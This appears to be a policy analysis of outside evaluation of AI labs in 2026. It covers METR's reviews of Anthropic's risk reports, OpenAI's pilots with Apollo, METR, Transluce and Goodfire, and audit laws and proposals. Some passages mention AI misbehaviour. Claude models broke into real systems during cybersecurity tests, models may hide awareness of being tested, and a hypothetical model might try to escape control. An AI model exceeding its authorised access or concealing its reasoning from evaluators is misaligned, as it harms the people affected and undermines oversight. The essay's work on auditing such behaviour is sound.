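METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that, in METR's view, provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could redact any of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and methodology but changed none of their conclusions.

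The published conclusions appear to be the reviewers' own. But the clean record doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a harsher review, and if a company vetoed one, the public might have no review to read. Given the May verdict, a veto over criticism alone seems less likely.

The October reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or whether Anthropic had left some out. Under the same terms, someone reviewing an interpretability claim would read a write-up of a probe without access to the activations. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future.

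METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and computing use, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff.

METR could state its main conclusions freely. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important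 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know what METR concluded, but much of the evidence is redacted, so they can't check whether it supports the conclusion. This matters more than usual because other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

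Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but the hidden evidence could be informative without being more alarming. For example, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress, so readers can't tell how firmly it supported METR's view that no such bottleneck was visible.

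People who had seen only public material also reached different conclusions than Anthropic did. The company's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the earlier rate of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in this assessment and had not read the unredacted report. The published range includes values well below two, so the headline estimate alone can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

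METR's access revealed doubts about Anthropic's research speed that readers could not have found in the public documents. Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

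The public sentence left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic felt, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Checking a system card against the internal draft could be equally useful for interpretability and would take far less work than repeating the experiments.

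The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which drew on one document, and a great deal from the November assessment, which drew on some of the company's most sensitive data. Interpretability findings would probably be heavily redacted too, because details of a model's internals could also help competitors. A company might let an evaluator publish that a lie probe works but redact the layer, the training examples and the scores. Readers would then have the conclusion without these details, on which probe results depend heavily.

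Outside scrutiny can also help before the evaluators write anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, it might not have looked at the missed transcripts so soon.

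### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. OpenAI has procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, as well as for cooling-off periods.

Apollo will write one report on whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of how it intervened in training.

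OpenAI and METR intend to start with misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results.) METR would set its own priorities within that run and could experiment on relevant checkpoints. This could address how bad behaviour arises in training, a question the Hugging Face investigation left out. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

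Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks to review a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can request more access, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

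| Term | METR's completed work | OpenAI's November pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hugging Face: transcripts, agents' messages and conversations with nine researchers. Anthropic: one internal report in October, then confidential data and interviews for the November assessment | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff. METR: checkpoints and records from one training run. Transluce: a few models, raw reasoning and selected tests. Goodfire: model internals |
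| Payment | None, but METR accepts free use of models | Transluce takes none, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR's policy is to take none |
| Choice of questions | Hugging Face: seven agreed questions. October review: one section of Anthropic's report | Apollo tests four claims that it had proposed. METR sets priorities within the chosen run. Transluce reviews OpenAI's existing tests |
| Staff approval | OpenAI invited the Hugging Face team | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to |
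| Redaction right | Any non-public information. Anthropic also had a veto in October | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Unreleased models | Hugging Face: METR published findings about an internal model but could not run it | Apollo can study some. Transluce can study at least one but cannot publish results about it |
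| Appeal | METR negotiated wording with OpenAI and could tell readers about important redactions | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

The rule on internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal, and METR could describe its behaviour publicly. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, it could tell OpenAI but publish only what it learned from released models.

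Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's managers can't keep a bad result to themselves. This is a real safeguard, but the public would depend on the committee to act, and the committee belongs to the same organisation.

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that the company had trained four probes for deception and reported only the one that looked reassuring, Apollo would have to leave the claim out unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the other three results. Apollo could still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good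 Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Such a rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it would do less harm if Apollo could search the company's experiment records itself.

### Goodfire's role and ties

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals. OpenAI says Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own software to help monitor training runs, find the causes of faults and improve alignment. Goodfire could, for instance, track how a model's internal representation of its grader changes between checkpoints.

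Goodfire is well qualified for this work, as its candid test of circuit tracing showed. If it uses its own tools on OpenAI's models, it could also catch errors that OpenAI's researchers would miss by relying on their own tools.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses. That promise is much looser than Apollo's commitment to publish two reports on named subjects, including their limitations. Goodfire could keep its promise by publishing a new method and a few interesting examples, without telling the public whether a particular model was safe.

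Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The description of the work supports him, though "contract" may not be quite the right word because it is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire. An auditor tests a claim for people who can't test it themselves, whereas Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI improve its product, so the work is closer to collaborative research. This may do more for safety than an audit would, because the people who receive the findings can change the training the same week, but it gives outsiders little new reason to trust OpenAI's account of its models.

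Goodfire's financial ties are another reason for caution. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal suggests Goodfire cares about staying separate, but it could change its mind, and the sale price would be far larger than any audit fee. If Goodfire's owners thought publishing a damaging finding would reduce the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, the expected cost to them would be $50 million.

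Anthropic also has a tie to Goodfire, which named it among the investors in a $50 million funding round announced in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of a company that is studying the internals of OpenAI's models. The two ties could give Goodfire opposing incentives, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They could also conflict with the condition in the September open letter that AI companies should not own their evaluators, although a small stake may not count as ownership.

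Goodfire could make its work more like an audit without giving up the collaboration. It could choose a few questions in advance, such as whether a model represents its grader when it misbehaves, and commit to publishing the answers whatever they are. It could also disclose who pays for the work and who owns its shares.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

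She also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Access would expose a lot of irrelevant and private material, but it would also show what researchers said to one another about an experiment before anyone wrote the official version. Those messages may be the best record of results that a team dropped.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

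Both sides can be right, because the access is deep compared with what evaluators had in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface, but less than Altman promised in September. Transluce's description of its access confirms the shortfall in its pilot, and Mowshowitz, who praises OpenAI's choice of partners, sees the same shortfall in the programme as a whole. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the limits are temporary.

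OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company published in September. Security researchers allow time for fixes because describing an open flaw invites attacks. That reason doesn't apply to an interpretability finding that gives outsiders no means of attack. If a developer learns that a model hides its awareness of being tested and retrains it before the finding is published, the finding will describe a version that no longer exists. The assessor would need to test the new version too, because retraining may have removed the awareness or only made it harder to detect.

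### Interpretability findings so far

As of early December 2026, no outside evaluator placed inside an AI company appears to have published an independent interpretability finding. The Hugging Face investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are evidence about behaviour, not activations. METR's work at Anthropic concerned the speed of research and the quality of the company's arguments. The main projects on METR's front page include tests of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, but no study of a closed model's internals.

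This is partly because Transluce is only just starting and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. But most of the evaluators didn't set out to do interpretability. Transluce is reviewing tests of behaviour, and METR's plan for OpenAI relies on sampling models and reading records. Apollo may need activations to judge whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. Goodfire is the most likely to publish a finding about a model's internals first, though its role is the least like an auditor's.

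## What laws and voluntary agreements require

The outside evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 were there by invitation. A law could require companies to grant such access, and several governments have begun to write rules for AI audits. For interpretability, the important questions about each rule are whether it requires an outsider to take part, who chooses and pays the outsider, whether the outsider can examine a model's internals, and what the public can read.

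### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale dangers, such as people losing control of a model. A Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

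Three provisions of the Code deal with evaluators' access. The quotations below are from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word.)

| Provision | Who gets access | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4 | Model evaluation teams | "adequate access to the model", "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" |
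| Appendix 3.5 | Independent external evaluators | "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)" |
| Measure 3.5 | Independent external evaluators, once the model is on the market | "adequate free access" to the most capable version and its "chains-of-thought" |

Appendix 3.5 refers back to Appendix 3.4, so as written the same standard applies to in-house and external evaluators. Apollo Research, however, reads Appendix 3.4 as describing in-house evaluators, and wants official guidance on what external evaluators should get under Appendix 3.5.

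The words "as appropriate" can leave outside evaluators unable to check a developer's findings. Suppose a developer's own team uses probes to look for awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's written output, while an outside evaluator tests whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Access to activations is appropriate for the first task but arguably not for the second. Both groups then have adequate access, but the outside evaluator can't check the developer's probes. Apollo would address this with access parity, which gives outsiders the same access as the developer's team unless the company can show they don't need it.

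The developer has to tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, what access it gave to each group, so the office could notice a large difference. The public probably couldn't, because the developer has to publish only a summary of its report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside evaluators' reports also go to the AI Office if confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

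A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The second exemption could matter for interpretability because few organisations can do interpretability work on a frontier model.

The access that the Code promises evaluators after a model's release includes a version with the fewest safeguards, but not activations. Under the Code, the developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, by contrast, had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol altogether. The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing outsiders' tests without permission during the main risk assessment, which would solve part of the mutual privacy problem.

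Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has also had the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. A developer that sells its models in the EU can't refuse the Commission as easily as Anthropic could decline to submit its latest model to a British institute in September. But access could mean anything from a customer's interface to full white-box access, so the effect on interpretability depends on what the Commission asks for.

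### State laws in the US

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists their main requirements as safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

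Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Both laws therefore leave interpretability to the developer, including whether to do any.

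Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act requires yearly independent audits from January 2028. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Anthropic probably couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor if it still has a stake in the company, but OpenAI, which only considered buying Goodfire, perhaps could. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

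The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits make sense for confidential documents, but an interpretability researcher would also need permission to record activations on the developer's machines. The law doesn't specify whether activations count as materials.

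The bigger limitation is the audit's scope. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. If the company hasn't committed to interpretability work in that framework, it can pass without anyone examining its models' internals.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The report must explain the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so readers could at least learn whether the auditor had examined the model's internals. The state also receives a redacted copy, which is much less information than the FDA gets from a drug company.

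NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the law, arguing that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. Companies could nevertheless face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, also says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that reliable evaluations are notoriously hard to design.

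The objection is weaker for Illinois's audits than it would be for an interpretability requirement. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without having to decide how best to detect when a model is lying. Standard terms for evaluations, such as AEF-1, already exist.

Other states are trying to create the missing standards and auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will develop standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend how to license auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes these laws as groundwork. They don't require developers to hire an auditor. If California defines an audit broadly,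 its ban could also affect academics who test models without being hired to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group in Congress led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. OpenAI said that month that it supported parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never backed a federal requirement for outside assessment until then.

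The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two levels of outside checking in the bill. A large developer would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois, and would publish a redacted report. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

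An IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed them. It could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary's power would be weaker than the FDA's over new drugs, but it would still give an IVO far more backing than an embedded evaluator has.

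The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to submit their proposed methods for approval. The government would have to revoke a licence if its holder lost that independence or if new technology made the holder's methods obsolete.

A developer could still pick the most lenient IVO, but losing its licence would be expensive for the IVO. With the earlier example's figures of $2 million in fees and a 5% chance of being caught, softening a report would be unprofitable if getting caught cost the IVO more than $40 million ($2 million ÷ 0.05). A firm that only does verification could plausibly lose that much.

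An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, perhaps including minor ones.

The bill would stop states from setting their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such rules. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois's audits might never happen, although federal audits would start within about a year.

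### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for how governments should regulate advanced AI. Under it, each covered developer would regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see unredacted versions of the latest risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models, and question the developer. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's key claims and whether the redactions mattered.

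Anthropic wants to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. In its framework, it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high, and that evaluators could be paid from a common fund. Random assignment and central payment were both part of the Gujarat experiment, so good evidence supports the proposal. But these are suggestions, and a government could adopt the framework's firm requirements while still letting each developer choose and pay its evaluator.

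The framework doesn't mention activations or other model internals. Evaluators could publish most of what they found, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. A developer might use that exception to stop an evaluator from disclosing which layer a probe had read.

Another of its requirements could do more for interpretability. A developer's public risk report should let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all of the company's information. A company that published only its most reassuring analysis would fail this requirement, but only someone who had seen its other analyses could prove it.

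Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough, and that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. The company later circulated a bill in Congress that seems to have been weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

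The draft took the lighter option in both provisions, though neither strictly contradicts the June framework, which proposed only exploring licences and listed court enforcement among several options. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it a self-regulatory plan. Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,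 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

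An auditor hired in December may have little to audit at first, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place. The board committees aim to meet by the same date. A company could therefore comply with every deadline before its auditor had found anything. The accord also doesn't define independence, as Desai complained, so a company could hire almost any firm.

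### Which positions the rules adopt

| Rule or proposal | Must an outsider take part? | Who chooses the outsider? | What the outsider can examine | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exemptions | The developer | The model, including activations "as appropriate" | A summary of the developer's report, and whatever evaluators can publish |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | The developer's own reports |
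| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, which also pays | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, every year, plus an IVO for the largest developers | The developer, but an IVO needs a licence | For IVOs, unredacted materials, records and assessments | A redacted audit report |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | Yes | The developer, unless a government assigns evaluators | Unredacted reports and the most capable models | The evaluator's review |
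| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes | The developer | Whether internal controls work | No audit report promised |

None of the rules and proposals in the table relies on independent auditors alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the findings to developers, while the others have the developer investigate and an outsider check. The Code and Anthropic's framework move a little further towards independent auditing. The Code requires outsiders to run their own evaluations as well as review the developer's, and under Anthropic's framework evaluators would give their own assessment of the risks.

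None of them explicitly requires independent interpretability work either. The Code comes closest by mentioning activations, but its examples of evaluation methods are things like benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and simulations. An outside evaluator could satisfy the Code with those.

### How interpretability could become compulsory

The Code could come to require interpretability without any change to its text. It calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations and for techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. For this reason, Anthropic already suppresses models' awareness of being tested. If the AI Office decided that such experiments were the state of the art, outside evaluators would have a strong claim to the access needed to run them. Apollo wants guidance to this effect.

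Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could refuse to license an IVO whose methods relied entirely on what models write, on the grounds that models can recognise a test without writing that they have. Whether officials would do this depends partly on how well interpretability methods work, since probes that miss unfamiliar kinds of lie would be a weak basis for a licence.

Illinois may offer the most practical route to auditing interpretability findings, because its law already bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the yearly audit covers compliance with that ban. Suppose a developer writes that one probe found no sign that a model would try to escape its control, but leaves out three other probes that did. An auditor could reasonably ask for the records of all four. The developer might reply that it left out the three in good faith because it thought they were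 faulty. The law accepts that defense if the statement was reasonable, and the auditor would need someone who understands probes to judge whether it was.
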